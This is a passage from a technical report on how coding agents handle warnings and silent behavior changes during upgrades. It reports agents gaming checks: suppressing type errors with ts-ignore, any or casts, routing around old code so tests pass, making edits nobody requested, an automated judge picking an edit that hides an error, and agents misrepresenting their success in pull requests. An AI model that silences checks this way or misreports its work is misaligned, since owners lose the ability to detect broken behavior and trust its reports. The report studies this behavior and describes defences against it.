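On a smaller set of 26 cases, GPT-4.1 succeeded in 7 without any information and in 16 with a single source such as the changelog, while BDUpdater succeeded in 24. In all ten cases where a single source wasn't enough, the source lacked essential information, and in seven of them it gave no guidance on adapting the code. BDUpdater also follows a more elaborate procedure than a single request to a model, so the increase from 16 to 24 isn't due to information alone.

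On BBCBench, BDUpdater did much worse. The researchers' adapted version identified the responsible function about as often as BBCFixer did, in roughly 60% of runs with either model, but with qwen3-coder it ran out of steps in 57.3% of runs. The researchers read the 54 failures from the first round. In about half, the agent had spent most of its budget collecting information. In about a third, it had seen the right text but then edited the wrong file or wrote a wrong fix, because documentation describes what changed in the library, not what a particular project has to do about it.

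This was a harsh test for BDUpdater. Xia and colleagues designed the tool to collect its records once for each library release and reuse them for every affected project, but here each run had to use some of its 100 steps to collect them again. They also excluded releases with more than 20 breaking changes, giving lodash as an example, because the records would be too long for the model.

### What a compiler message adds

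A good warning could save the agent most of the work of finding what caused a behavior change. Researchers have tested how compiler messages affect coding agents, but those messages were about speed, not behavior changes.

The messages concern auto-vectorization, in which a compiler rewrites a loop so that the processor handles several repetitions at once. The compiler does this only if it can tell that the result will stay the same. Otherwise it can print a remark that explains what stopped it. Here is a loop, similar to those in the experiments, that Clang, a widely used C compiler, leaves alone:

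```c
for (int i = 0; i < n - 1; i++) {
    price[i] *= rate[i];
    total[i] += price[i + 1] * qty[i];
}
```

Each repetition reads `price[i + 1]`, which the next repetition overwrites. If the processor updated several prices at once, the second line would read some of them too late. Saving `price[i + 1]` in a temporary variable at the start of each repetition lets Clang vectorize the loop without changing the totals.

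In *AI Coding Agents Need Better Compiler Remarks*, Deo, Campanoni and McMichen (2026) asked Qwen2.5-Coder, a small model with 7 billion parameters, to change loops from a standard collection of 151 so that the compiler would vectorize them. The researchers repeated this 100 times per loop with and without the compiler's remarks. Each time, the agent had one attempt, plus up to three tries at correcting syntax errors. The researchers compared the program's output before and after the edit to catch changes in behavior.

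Clang's remarks raised the agent's success rate from 0.80% to 2.68%, a factor of 3.3, and those of Intel's compiler raised it from 2.38% to 6.95%, a factor of 2.9. The agent still failed more than 90% of the time in both cases.

Deo's (2026) master's thesis, *How the Temperature Sweep Can Help Design Compiler Diagnostics*, repeated the Clang experiment with a newer model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, on the 62 loops that Clang can't vectorize as written. The agent succeeded in 5.48% of attempts without Clang's messages and 15.15% with them, or 2.8 times as often.

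The effect of the messages was uneven. They made no difference on 48 of the 62 loops, helped on ten and did harm on four. For the average to rise as much as it did, those ten loops must have improved by about 60 percentage points each. A t-test on the average is significant (p = 0.0032), but a sign test, which only counts how many loops got better or worse, is not (p = 0.18). Deo attributes this to the many ties.

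Deo and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is the compiler's messages and not the agent. This seems too strong, because the model clearly matters as well. Without any messages, the success rate rose from 0.80% with the older model to 5.48% with the newer one. This almost sevenfold increase is larger than the increase from adding messages with either model, although the prompts may have differed between the two studies.

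### Describing a problem and prescribing a fix

A message can describe what is wrong, prescribe what to do about it, or both. Deo's thesis proposes a way to measure the two separately, called CANARY, which relies on a setting called temperature. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If *zᵢ* is its score for token *i* and *T* is the temperature, it picks that token with probability

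*pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)*

At a low temperature, the model almost always picks the highest-scoring token, and its choices vary more as the temperature rises. Deo proposes that a model at low temperature will closely follow an explicit instruction, while turning a description into a fix takes more exploration. The "prescriptiveness score" therefore measures how much a message changes the success rate at a temperature of 0.2. A message counts as descriptive if it helps more at a higher temperature.

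| Clang's message | What it contains | Change at low temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Can't reorder floating-point operations | The cause and an instruction that works | +6.6 points |
| Loop may exit early and also writes to memory | The cause only | +5.0 points |
| Value not identified as a reduction | A vague cause | −0.3 points |
| Unsafe dependent memory operations | The cause and an instruction that doesn't work | −1.3 points |
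| The same message, rewritten | A more exact cause and a general technique | +14.1 points |

The second message contains no instruction, yet it did almost as well as the first, because the fix is fairly obvious once the agent knows the cause. So the score measures how useful a message is at low temperature, whether or not it gives an instruction. The test for descriptiveness can also mislead. Deo points out that the floating-point message passed it only because the agent did worse at higher temperatures *without* the message.

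Clang prints the fourth message for loops like the one with the prices. It recommends adding a line that tells the compiler to split the loop, but the line didn't work for any loop in the collection. Deo removed that advice, stated the type of conflict ("write-after-read") and suggested splitting the loop by hand. The score rose from −1.3 to +14.1 points. Deo made all three changes at once, so it isn't clear which of them helped.

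Deo and colleagues had found even larger gains with the small model when they wrote messages by hand. Success on write-after-read conflicts rose by 35 to 45 points. But their example message gives the model the whole solution, because it names both places in the code and suggests saving the value in a temporary variable.

Vague messages sometimes did harm. After reading the message about a value that isn't a "reduction", the 7-billion-parameter model often broke the program's logic trying to satisfy the compiler. But the message's average effect in that study was zero or slightly positive, so the harm was limited to certain loops.

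Even a correct instruction can be risky. Clang won't vectorize a loop that adds up floating-point numbers, because that would change the order of the additions, and rounding makes the order matter. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 100,000,000, then 1, then −100,000,000 gives 0, but adding the 1 last gives 1. Clang's message recommends adding a line that lets the compiler reorder the additions. Deo found that the agent inserted this line in all 100 attempts, although its prompt told it to preserve the program's exact behavior. The thesis treats this as a strength of the message. But if the program's owner cared about the last few digits, the agent would have silently changed the program's behavior by following the compiler's advice.

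*Silent Degradation during Auto-Vectorization of bf16/fp16 on RISC-V Under LLVM* (2026) shows another weakness of Clang's messages. In code for AI models that uses compact number formats, Clang prints the same message whether the programmer could fix a slowdown with a compiler option or can't avoid it. Rust's drop-order warning also uses the same text for harmless and harmful cases.

### How Rust marks suggestions that are safe to apply

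According to *Errors and lints*, a chapter of the Rust Project's guide for compiler developers, the main text of an error or warning shouldn't suggest a fix. Suggestions belong in a separate "help" part, and each has a level that indicates how far a tool can rely on it. The project's *Enum Applicability* defines four levels.

| Level | Meaning | Should a tool apply it automatically? |
|---|---|---|
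| `MachineApplicable` | Definitely what the user intended, or keeps the code's exact meaning | Yes |
| `MaybeIncorrect` | Should be valid code, but may not be what the user intended | No |
| `HasPlaceholders` | Contains gaps that the user has to fill in | No |
| `Unspecified` | Nobody has determined how reliable it is | No |

The guide advises developers to be conservative when choosing a level. Deo's results support this, since a wrong instruction did slightly more harm than no message.

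But an agent may not see the level. Rust's compiler includes it in JSON output, a structured format for other programs, but the guide's example of ordinary terminal output shows only the suggested code. An agent that reads the terminal can't tell a safe suggestion from a doubtful one. A harness could easily fix this by requesting the JSON output and passing the level to the agent.

A fix can qualify as `MachineApplicable` by matching what the user intended or by keeping the code's exact meaning, and for behavior changes the two can differ. For example, the `if_let_rescope` lint suggests a rewrite that keeps the code's exact meaning, including the deadlock described earlier. The lint's documentation in the Rust Project's source code leaves it to programmers to accept or reject the rewrite. An agent that runs `cargo fix` and moves on accepts the rewrite without considering whether to reject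 it.

### Would better messages help with behavior changes?

Some of the results on optimization messages probably also apply to warnings about behavior changes. A model that inserts a recommended line in every attempt will presumably also follow the recommendation in a deprecation warning. Python's warning about `utcnow()` recommends a call that behaves differently, so an agent that follows it without further checking could introduce the errors described earlier.

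Showing the old and new behavior side by side may also help. In the BBCBench runs where the agent never identified the cause, it passed more often with BBCFixer's evidence than without it (38.5% versus 32.7% for qwen3-coder, and 50.9% versus 43.5% for GLM-4.5-Air). The researchers think this is because the agent can work out what to change from the old and new return values, even without a full diagnosis. The runs with and without the evidence don't contain the same cases, so this comparison is only weak evidence. A compiler usually can't print these values because it doesn't run the program, but a library that still supports both behaviors could.

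The measure of success in these experiments is harder to apply to warnings about behavior changes. With vectorization, the goal is a faster loop with the same behavior, and the compiler reports whether it vectorized the loop. But a wrong edit can remove a warning about a behavior change, so the warning's disappearance doesn't show that the edit is correct. A clearer message might therefore help agents remove the warning without helping them choose the right behavior.

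Responding to Rust's drop-order warning also means inspecting code that may not need an edit, which none of the Clang messages required. The vectorization experiments counted an attempt as a success only if the agent changed the code, so they can't show whether an agent would inspect code and then leave it unchanged.

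## How often do agents silence a check instead of fixing the code?

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often coding agents suppress warnings, or a study of how they respond to warnings about silent behavior changes. Joos and colleagues built an agent that did suppress warnings, but they designed it to suppress every one it judged to be a false positive, so its behavior is little evidence of what other agents do.

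A count of suppressions is of little use without the number of warnings the agent saw. Five suppressions would be worrying after six warnings but might be fine after 500. Pull requests, which supply much of the data on agents' habits, show the suppressions an agent added but not the warnings it saw.

Researchers have measured some related behaviors, such as bypassing type checks and leaving old code in place. These measurements give a rough idea of how readily agents choose an edit that satisfies a check over one that solves the problem.

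### Ways to make a check pass

TypeScript is a version of JavaScript in which programmers can declare what type of value a variable holds. A compiler checks these declarations before the program runs. A failed check is an error, not a warning, but an agent can silence both in much the same ways. Suppose a library's `getPrice` function used to return a number and now returns text:

```typescript
const price: number = getPrice(item);  // type error after the upgrade
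const total = price + 5;
```

For an item that costs 20, the total used to be 25. JavaScript joins text and numbers when it adds them, so under the new version the total would be the text "205". The type error stops this from going unnoticed, unless an agent makes one of these edits:

```typescript
// @ts-ignore
const price: number = getPrice(item);               // inline suppression

const price: any = getPrice(item);                  // looser type

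const price = getPrice(item) as unknown as number;  // cast
```

The type `any` accepts every value and turns off most checks on it. A cast tells the compiler to treat a value as a different type, without converting it. With any of these three edits, the program builds but calculates the wrong total. A fix that preserves the program's behavior would convert the text to a number with `Number(getPrice(item))`.

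An agent can also disable a rule, put a condition around the old code, or weaken a test. These changes normally all appear in the diff a reviewer reads, but some are much easier to notice than others.

| Edit | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Inline suppression | A comment or annotation beside the code, easy to search for |
| Disabled rule | A line in a settings file, often far from the code it affects |
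| Looser type | One changed word in an ordinary declaration |
| Cast | A few extra words that may look routine |
| Guard around old code | A new condition, with the old code still in place |
| Weakened test | A changed expectation, which can look like a legitimate update |

Some ways of silencing a check don't appear in the diff. For example, if an agent disables a rule with a command-line option when it runs the build, only the log of its run will show this. Among edits that silence a check, weakened tests are probably the best studied, and they were rare in the failed upgrades that Luo and colleagues examined.

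*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) describes an agent's pull request that caused build failures because it overlooked an incompatibility between a Go project's linter (the tool that runs its lints) and Go 1.24.1. A later revision updated the linter, disabled some of its checks, and let the build continue even if the linter failed. This was a sensible stopgap if a proper fix came soon, but in the meantime a genuine lint failure wouldn't stop the build either.

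### Type checks in agents' pull requests

*Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) provides the best evidence on looser types and casts. They started with 33,596 agent pull requests and 5,080 human ones from AIDev, a public dataset, and used text patterns to find those that appeared to change types in TypeScript code. GPT-4o then classified each one, and a second GPT-4o agent checked the classification. This left 545 pull requests by agents and 269 by people.

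The researchers used text patterns to count type constructs in the changed code. Agents added `any` an average of 2.16 times per pull request, compared with 0.24 times for people. Agents also used more casts and more non-null assertions, which tell the compiler to assume that a value isn't missing.

Lee and colleagues conclude that agents are "more prone" to use `any`. The averages support this, but they probably don't describe a typical pull request. The reported effect size (a Cohen's d of 0.32) implies a standard deviation of about six, so a few pull requests with many `any`s may account for much of the difference.

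The agents' counts may also be higher because their pull requests contained more new code, since the study counted per pull request and not per line. Agents used more of every advanced type construct in the study, including those that make code safer. Each agent used between 5.5 and 6.7 different advanced constructs per pull request, compared with 2.7 for people. Among the agents, Cursor added 2.46 `any`s for each one it removed, while Copilot removed more than it added.

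Lee and colleagues say their results indicate that agents "prioritize compilation success over long-term type soundness". This may be right, but a finished pull request doesn't show whether an `any` silenced an error or was just the first type the agent wrote. The pull requests also date from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the agents available at the end of 2026.

The acceptance rates give little sign that reviewers are more lenient with agents. Among pull requests with a decision, maintainers accepted about 52% from agents and 91% from people. Agents have the higher rate only when undecided pull requests are included. Maintainers accepted 45.8% of all the agents' pull requests and 25.3% of the human ones, which Lee and colleagues call surprising given the type problems. Maintainers rejected 42.6% of the agents' pull requests and 2.6% of the human ones, and the remaining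 72% of human pull requests were presumably still open.

### How often people suppress warnings

People suppress warnings too. *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined 46 open-source Python projects that use the static analyzer Pylint and found 7,357 suppressions in the code, or 1.1 per 1,000 lines. One project had 3,200 of them, and 14 had none.

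Many of these suppressions were for minor matters. About 35% concerned conventions such as naming, and about 10% concerned runtime errors and bugs.

In ten of the projects, the researchers checked whether each suppression still hid a warning. About half (952 of 1,873) no longer did, sometimes because somebody had fixed the code and forgotten to delete the comment. Old suppressions can also hide new problems. One comment at the top of a file hid three warnings at first. It later hid 56 more, all about a different attribute.

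Hu and colleagues studied why people suppress warnings by reading code changes, writing to developers, and examining student projects in Java and JavaScript. False positives were the most common reason (158 cases, or 34.4%), but 51 of them came from one tool that couldn't handle certain JavaScript keywords. In the Python projects alone, 63 of the 206 suppressed warnings were false positives, while 100 were due to developers' own decisions, mostly because the project followed a different convention.

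The most useful comparison for agents is probably the 26 of the 206 Python warnings, about one in eight, where developers agreed with the warning but decided that fixing the code would take too much work for too little benefit. An agent that silences a correct warning to save effort is doing what some developers do, though people usually know more about what the project can tolerate.

We can't tell from these figures whether agents suppress more than people do, because Hu and colleagues counted suppressions that had accumulated in whole projects over years, while Lee and colleagues counted constructs added in individual pull requests. The human figure understates how much people hide, because 26 of the 46 projects also filtered warnings through settings files, which Hu and colleagues didn't count.

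### Keeping old code behind a condition

Agents can also satisfy a check by adding code around the part that should go. Here is an example with the deprecated `utcnow()`:

```python
if sys.version_info >= (3, 12):
    now = datetime.now(timezone.utc)
else:
    now = datetime.utcnow()
```

Python 3.12 no longer prints a warning, because it never reaches the old call. But `now` has a time zone under Python 3.12 and none under older versions, so the rest of the program has to handle two kinds of value. A library that supports several versions of Python may need a condition like this, but both branches should return the same kind of value.

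*To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents keep code that a human developer removed. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects with tests for each solution, and collected patches from five 2025 models running in the OpenHands harness. A language model then sorted 2,358 patches by how they treated the code the developer had removed.

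| Treatment of the code the developer removed | Patches | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Removed or replaced most of it | 1,197 | 85.2% |
| Kept it and added a condition or bypass | 684 | 72.2% |
| Addressed the issue elsewhere | 477 | 39.6% |

Of the 1,703 patches that passed, 494 (29.0%) kept the old code and added a condition or bypass. The share among failed patches was also 29.0%, so the tests were no more likely to reject these patches than others. In the most common form, a new condition handles the case in the bug report and the old code handles everything else.

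Failing to find the right place explains only part of this. On tasks that all five models solved, they edited the right file for more than 92% of the lines the developer had deleted, but deleted only 45% to 52% of those lines.

To see whether newer models do the same, Ebrahimi and colleagues chose 34 tasks in which deletions made up at least a quarter of the developer's patch. They gave each task an extra check that fails if a particular piece of the code the developer deleted is still there. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each attempted every task. Of the 136 attempts, 86 (63.2%) passed the original tests and 57 (41.9%) also passed the new check. Adding the check lowered every model's pass rate, by 17.6 to 23.5 percentage points.

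This drop shows that ordinary tests often don't reveal whether an agent removed the old path or only routed some cases around it. It doesn't show that a third of the passing patches misbehave, because the new check inspects the source code without running it, and Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that a patch can keep the old code and still be a valid repair. They also chose tasks that involved deleting code, so the drop would probably be smaller on a random sample.

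CanItDelete, a separate benchmark, tests whether models can delete code when explicitly told to. Its 200 tasks come from real code changes that only removed code, each in at least three places. The model receives the whole file and a description of what to remove. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 79% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 74%.

Explicitly telling the models to delete the code without a workaround changed their success rate by at most 2.5 percentage points in either direction, so forbidding workarounds in the prompt may do little to prevent them. Giving the models the exact lines to delete helped more. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 97.7% on the 173 tasks it attempted this way, but GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 80.5% because it often deleted too much or added code.

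Adding deletion examples to a small model's training data helped somewhat. Ebrahimi and colleagues made these examples 0.7% of the training data for a model with 7 billion parameters. The share of tasks on which the model left required deletions undone fell from 80.4% to 66.5%, but nearly half of that improvement was offset by an increase in other faulty edits, mostly ones that removed too much.

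### Edits that nobody requested

An agent can also change a program's behavior by editing code unrelated to the warning. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents using 2025 models for unrequested edits while they wrote functions, moved or deleted code, and ran or tested existing functions.

On the function-writing tasks, OpenHands with GPT-5 made an unrequested "body change" in 59.33% of cases. For these tasks, the researchers compared only the docstring, the text that describes what a function does. Rewriting a docstring may annoy the code's owner, but it rarely changes how the program behaves.

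The file-management tasks are more relevant because the comparison covered the code as well. In some of these tasks, the agent had to move a function to another file, which shouldn't require changing the function itself. OpenHands with GPT-5 made unrequested changes to the function in 38% of the file-management tasks, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 30%. Some of these changes were probably also to docstrings, and Do and colleagues don't report how many altered the program's behavior.

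Agents sometimes edited existing files when the task was only to run or test a function. Claude Code did so in 8.5% of such cases and OpenHands with Gemini 2.5 Flash in 30%, while several other combinations of agent and model never did.

The agents seldom changed a function's signature (its name and parameters); the highest rate for any combination was 4.5%. Compilers can often catch a changed signature because calls to the function no longer match it, but the code inside the function can change without causing an error.

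Written rules did not help much here either. With rules about staying within the task, OpenHands with Gemini 2.5 Flash modified unrelated files less often (10.7% of cases instead of 15.2%) but made slightly more unrequested changes to functions (18.6% instead of 16.9%).

### An automated judge that preferred to hide an error

Some systems use a second model, or a second copy of the same one, to judge an agent's actions before they run. In *Mid-Harness*, Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) had an agent propose eight commands at each step and a judge pick one by comparing them in pairs. In one case the judge chose a setting that hid an error.

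The agent had to repair a web application so that its type check, build and tests all passed. It had to keep TypeScript's strict mode and was not allowed to edit the test files. By step 28, one test file still failed with the error TS6137 because it imported `@types/user`, a form of import that TypeScript rejects. The obvious repair was to import `user` instead, as TypeScript suggested, but that required editing the test file.

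Two of the eight proposals tried to hide the error in the settings of the test runner:

```javascript
diagnostics: { exclude: ['TS6137'] }   // the judge's score: 3
diagnostics: { ignoreCodes: [6137] }   // the judge's score: 9
```

The judge preferred the second because `ignoreCodes` is the documented way to suppress specific error codes. Part of its explanation was wrong, because it called `exclude` invalid when it is a valid option that takes file paths. With that choice, the code still passed all 16 of the project's tests and all 17 of the benchmark's. The agent failed this task in all three runs without a judge and passed it in all three with one.

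Choosing this setting was reasonable. The error concerned how a test imported a type, and TypeScript removes types before the program runs, so hiding the error probably didn't change the application's behavior. The setting also covered only one error code and applied only to tests, which is much narrower than turning off type checks. But it hides the same error in every other test file, so the agent should have told the owner and recommended correcting the import.

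The judge's instructions are more troubling than this particular choice. They assigned 8 or 9 points to "strong, low-risk progress that resolves a known blocker" and had no separate criterion for whether an action removes a problem or hides it. A judge using that scale could give a high score to suppressing Rust's drop-order warning in a project that treats warnings as errors, because the build would then pass.

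The instructions also told the judge to favor actions that make progress over those that only gather information. In another case from the paper, a task's written rule contradicted its worked example. Two proposed commands would have investigated the contradiction, and a third rewrote the program based on a guess. The judge chose the rewrite, scoring it 8 to 3 against one investigation and 6 to 2 against the other, and the finished program failed one of its 12 tests. An agent that receives a drop-order warning needs to inspect the destructors before editing anything, and a judge with these instructions might discourage that.

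### Would the owner find out?

A suppression is less dangerous if the agent reports it, because the owner can then decide whether to keep it. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found that only 1.7% of agents' pull requests had descriptions that were badly inconsistent with the code. In some of these, the description understated how much the agent had changed. A separate analysis used a language model to judge 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of them.

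Both rates are encouragingly low. But neither analysis would necessarily count it as a serious problem if a description is accurate overall but fails to mention a line that hides a warning. When the warning is about a silent behavior change, that line may be the only sign that the program will behave differently.

### Innocent explanations

Agents sometimes have good reasons to silence a check, and these would account for some of the behavior in these studies. The most obvious is that the warning is a false positive. The Rust edition lints produce so many false positives that a careful agent might suppress most of their warnings, so a high suppression rate for those lints wouldn't be evidence of carelessness.

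The user's instructions also matter. A user may want a prototype that builds today and not care about precise types, or may forbid edits to the one file that needs changing, as in the `@types/user` case. Lee and colleagues didn't study the effect of users' type-safety requirements, so some of the `any`s they counted may be what the users wanted.

Settings that turn warnings into errors are a third possible reason. After a compiler upgrade, a project that uses `-Werror` may fail to build because of dozens of new warnings, even if the agent's task is to fix one unrelated bug. Rewriting all the affected code would be the sort of unrequested editing that Do and colleagues counted as misbehavior. Suppressing the new warnings, listing them for the owner and fixing the bug would be more restrained.

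The same settings also give agents more reason to suppress warnings carelessly, and training may reward an agent for getting the build to pass. Suppressing a false positive is justified only if the agent checked that the warning was false. Finished code rarely shows whether it did, so researchers would need to read the logs of agents' runs to tell a justified suppression from a lucky guess.

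## How can an upgrade be checked for unintended behavior changes?

Spotify runs nearly 3,000 services in production. Its Fleet Management system makes large-scale changes to them every day and merges most of these automatically once they pass safety checks. In September 2026 the company reported that an automated dependency upgrade had passed the checks, failed in production and affected users. Singer's *AI Changed How Spotify Builds* doesn't say what the checks missed or whether an AI agent wrote the upgrade, so the incident is poor evidence about agents. But it shows that a company with years of practice at automated upgrades can still miss a bad one.

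Spotify responded by strengthening its safeguards, expanding its ability to roll back changes, and scheduling automated changes for the working hours of the teams that own the services. The last two measures limit the damage after a bad upgrade, but rolling back restores only the code. If an upgraded program spends a night writing timestamps that are two hours off, the wrong timestamps stay in the database after the rollback. It is better to find a behavior change before deployment, with methods that range from a rule for reviewers to a mathematical proof.

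### Rules about what an agent may silence

The easiest check is to look for edits that hide warnings, which doesn't require running the program. *Suppressions of Suppressions* (Abramov, 2025) describes a lint that forbids programmers to disable certain other lints. Facebook had a similar one, and a plugin for ESLint, a JavaScript lint tool, includes a rule called `no-restricted-disable` for the same purpose. A team lists the lints that are too dangerous to silence, and anyone who disables one of them gets a new violation in place of the old one.

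A programmer can disable this lint too, so Abramov suggests searching for such "double suppressions" and blocking the merge until a central team approves them. That should work for agents as well, provided the agent can't approve its own pull request.

Rust has a stricter built-in option, which is to set a lint to "forbid". The compiler then reports an error wherever the lint finds something and rejects any later attempt to lower the level. This would probably be a mistake for the drop-order lint, because many of its warnings are harmless. An agent that couldn't suppress them would have to rewrite harmless code to get a working build, and each rewrite could get the drop order wrong. Requiring a written reason for every suppression seems safer.

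These rules also miss anything that isn't a suppression, such as a cast, a looser type or a weakened test.

Another approach is to tell the agent which warnings to leave alone. Z3 is a widely used program that checks whether a set of logical constraints has a solution. In January 2026, Nikolaj Bjorner, one of its creators, added instructions to Z3's repository for an agent that fixes compiler warnings. A version from June, Z3's *Build Warning Fixer* (2026), has the agent build Z3 every day and open a pull request with its fixes. The agent must "NEVER make changes that could alter program behavior", and the instructions give examples of what to fix and what to skip.

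| Usually safe to fix | Skip |
|---|---|
| Local variables that nothing uses | Possible null pointers |
| Parameters left unused on purpose | Complex type conversions, where a fix might hide a bug |
| Sign conversions, with an explicit cast "when safe" | Code where speed is critical |
| Obvious typos in format strings | Anything that might be a real bug (file an issue instead) |

This is a sensible list, but the entry on sign conversions is riskier than it looks. Suppose a C++ program compares a signed number `i` with an unsigned `size`:

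```cpp
if (i < size) { ... }                         // warning
if (static_cast<unsigned>(i) < size) { ... }  // no warning
```

If `i` is −1, C++ converts it to 4,294,967,295 in both lines, so the comparison is false. The cast doesn't change the program's behavior, but it removes the only sign of a possible bug. The June instructions also describe "simple deprecations" as easy targets, and `utcnow()` would have looked like one.

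By August, the file had become Z3's *Clang-Tidy Warning Fixer* (2026), with stricter rules. In the June version, the agent was to run quick compilation checks "if possible". Now it has to rebuild Z3 and run the project's test program after every set of edits. It should "Prefer no PR over a risky PR", and it has to mention in its pull request any warnings it skipped on purpose. That last rule may be the most useful, because reviewers can then see what the agent decided not to touch.

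An agent that followed these rules would leave Rust's drop-order warning unfixed and report it. That is better than guessing, but a person would still have to resolve the warning. The rules also work only if the agent follows them, and Do and colleagues found that written rules about staying within the task made little difference.

### Comparing the compiled program after each edit

A harness can enforce a rule against changing behavior if it can detect such changes itself. *AgenticTyper* (Pohle, 2026) does this for agents that add type annotations to old JavaScript projects so that TypeScript's compiler can check the code.

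TypeScript's annotations have no effect when the program runs, so an edit that only adds annotations should leave the compiled JavaScript unchanged. After each edit, the harness compiles the file again, compares the result with the original output, and alerts the agent to any difference in what will run. Here are two ways to deal with a function whose `price` has no declared type:

```javascript
/** @param {number} price */
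function addShipping(price) {
    return price + 5;            // compiles to the same code as before
}

function addShipping(price) {
    return Number(price) + 5;    // compiles to different code: alert
}
```

The second edit may well be an improvement, since it gives 25 instead of "205" when the price is the text "20". But it changes what the program does, and the agent's task was only to add types.

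If the agent can't resolve an error without changing behavior, it adds the suppression comment `@ts-expect-error` and marks likely bugs for a person to review. TypeScript reports an error if the line below the comment no longer has one, so outdated comments can't go unnoticed like the outdated suppressions that Hu and colleagues found.

Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system cleared all 633 type errors in two company projects totaling 81,000 lines. It took 20 minutes and cost $25, whereas an experienced developer had needed a full working day. However, it added an average of 409 suppressions, so it probably hid well over half of the errors instead of fixing them. Pohle counts 383 of the suppressions as necessary and 26 as avoidable, for instance because the agent suppressed an error everywhere it appeared instead of fixing its source. That is a reasonable result under a rule against changing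 behavior, but the word "resolves" in the paper's abstract is generous.

These results come from the first of three planned phases. The last phase turns on TypeScript's strict checks, which often require real changes to the code, such as handling a missing value. The compiled output will then differ for legitimate reasons, so Pohle plans to rely on generated tests or manual checks.

The method doesn't work for a changed library, because the library's code isn't part of the file. In the coffee-shop plugin, `_.sample(venues, 3)` compiles to the same JavaScript whether lodash 3 or lodash 4 is installed, so the comparison would miss the broken upgrade. It would also flag the correct repair, `_.sampleSize(venues, 3)`, as a change.

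Checking is more promising for upgrades that change the language itself. Rust's compiler can print an intermediate form of each function in which destroying a value is an explicit step. A tool could produce this form under both the 2021 and 2024 editions and list the functions that differ. Unlike the drop-order lint, it would also catch the earlier example in which the program releases a lock before calling `next`, because the release and the call happen in a different order in each edition. The tool couldn't determine whether a difference matters to anyone.

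### Writing tests before the upgrade

To detect a change in a library, a check generally has to run the code that uses it. Many projects have no tests for much of that code. Raj, Baudry and Costa (2026), in *BreakGuard*, have a language model write the missing tests before the upgrade, in four steps:

1. Find every method in the project that calls the library.
2. Ask the model for a test file for each of these methods. The tests must use the real library and not a stand-in.
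3. Run the tests with the old library and keep those that compile and pass.
4. Run the remaining tests with the new library. A failure counts as a detected break.

The model doesn't see what changed in the library, so a project can keep the tests and reuse them for later upgrades.

The researchers tried this on 89 real Java upgrades that had broken a project, using three models and three amounts of surrounding code in the prompt. The best combination, GPT-4o with the whole class, detected 27 of the 89 breaks (30.3%). Most misses occurred because only 31 of the 89 upgrades had at least one test that compiled and passed with the old library. The tests detected the break in 27 of those 31.

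On average across all combinations, 80% of the test files didn't compile. Each model had one attempt and wasn't given the compiler's errors, most of which were about names or packages that didn't exist. A coding agent that can run the compiler would fix many of these errors, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so 30% is a low estimate of what the method can do now.

Across the nine combinations, 3,566 tests detected a break, but 95.1% of them did so by crashing on a missing class or method. Only 25 (0.7%) failed because they checked a value and it was wrong, which is a more worrying figure for silent changes.

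Raj and colleagues also looked at upgrades where every generated test kept passing. Of those 2,111 tests, 1,656 never loaded the class affected by the change. The researchers read a sample of 80 from the other 455.

| Why the test still passed | Tests |
|---|---|
| The library silently fell back to doing nothing | 37 |
| The test swallowed the error or didn't reach the changed code | 32 |
| The inputs didn't trigger the change | 11 |

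After an upgrade from version 1.7.36 to 2.0.2, the Java logging library SLF4J no longer recognized the project's existing logging component, so it fell back to discarding every message. The generated test logged a message and passed because no error occurred. SLF4J normally prints a warning when it falls back like this, but a test that checks only for errors will not detect it.

The models had to guess from the source code what each method ought to return, which helps explain why so few tests checked a value. A harness could avoid the guessing by running the old version first and recording the answer. For the pandas example, the difference would look like this:

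```python
def test_runs():
    zero_bulk_prices(orders)      # passes under pandas 2 and pandas 3

def test_recorded_result():
    zero_bulk_prices(orders)
    assert list(orders["price"]) == [10, 20, 0]    # fails under pandas 3
```

All 89 upgrades in the study had failed at least one of the project's own tests, which the researchers hid, so it's unclear how well the method finds breaks that existing tests miss. The sample included no harmless upgrades, so the study can't show how often the method raises false alarms.

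Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. With the best combination, generating the tests cost an average of $0.90 per upgrade. The tests detected 27 breaks in 89 upgrades, so each detected break cost about $3, not $0.90 as the abstract states.

### Finding the one loop that matters

A failing test shows that something changed, but the cause can be far away. Go's developers built a tool for this problem when they changed the meaning of loops in version 1.22. The following program stores three functions and then calls them:

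```go
var greet []func()
for _, name := range []string{"Ana", "Ben", "Cho"} {
	greet = append(greet, func() { fmt.Println("Hello", name) })
}
for _, g := range greet {
	g()
}
```

Before Go 1.22, every iteration of the loop shared one variable called `name`. By the time the functions ran, `name` held the last value, so the program greeted Cho three times. Since Go 1.22, each iteration has its own variable, and the program greets Ana, Ben and Cho. The code compiles without errors or warnings under both rules.

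As with Rust's editions, each project chooses the new meaning through a version line in a settings file, `go.mod`. *Proposal* (Chase and Cox, 2023), the design document for the change, describes two tools. A compiler option lists every loop that will compile differently, leaving out those that provably behave the same. The other tool, `bisect`, starts from a test that passes under the old meaning and fails under the new one. It reruns the test, each time applying the new meaning to a different set of loops. If the test fails with half of the loops switched, the search continues in that half. With 1,024 candidate loops and one loop causing the failure, ten rounds of halving are enough to find it. The tool then prints the loop's file and line number.

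Google used `bisect` to convert all its Go code. About one in 8,000 test packages failed under the new meaning. Many of the tests were slow and complicated, and the people doing the conversion didn't know the code. Chase and Cox found that the code's owners were far more likely to see the problem when someone pointed them to the exact line.

Once the tool has found the loop, a programmer can fix either meaning in place, whatever the version:

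```go
var name string
for _, name = range names { ... }   // one shared variable: old meaning

for _, name := range names {
	name := name                    // a copy for each round: new meaning
	...
}
```

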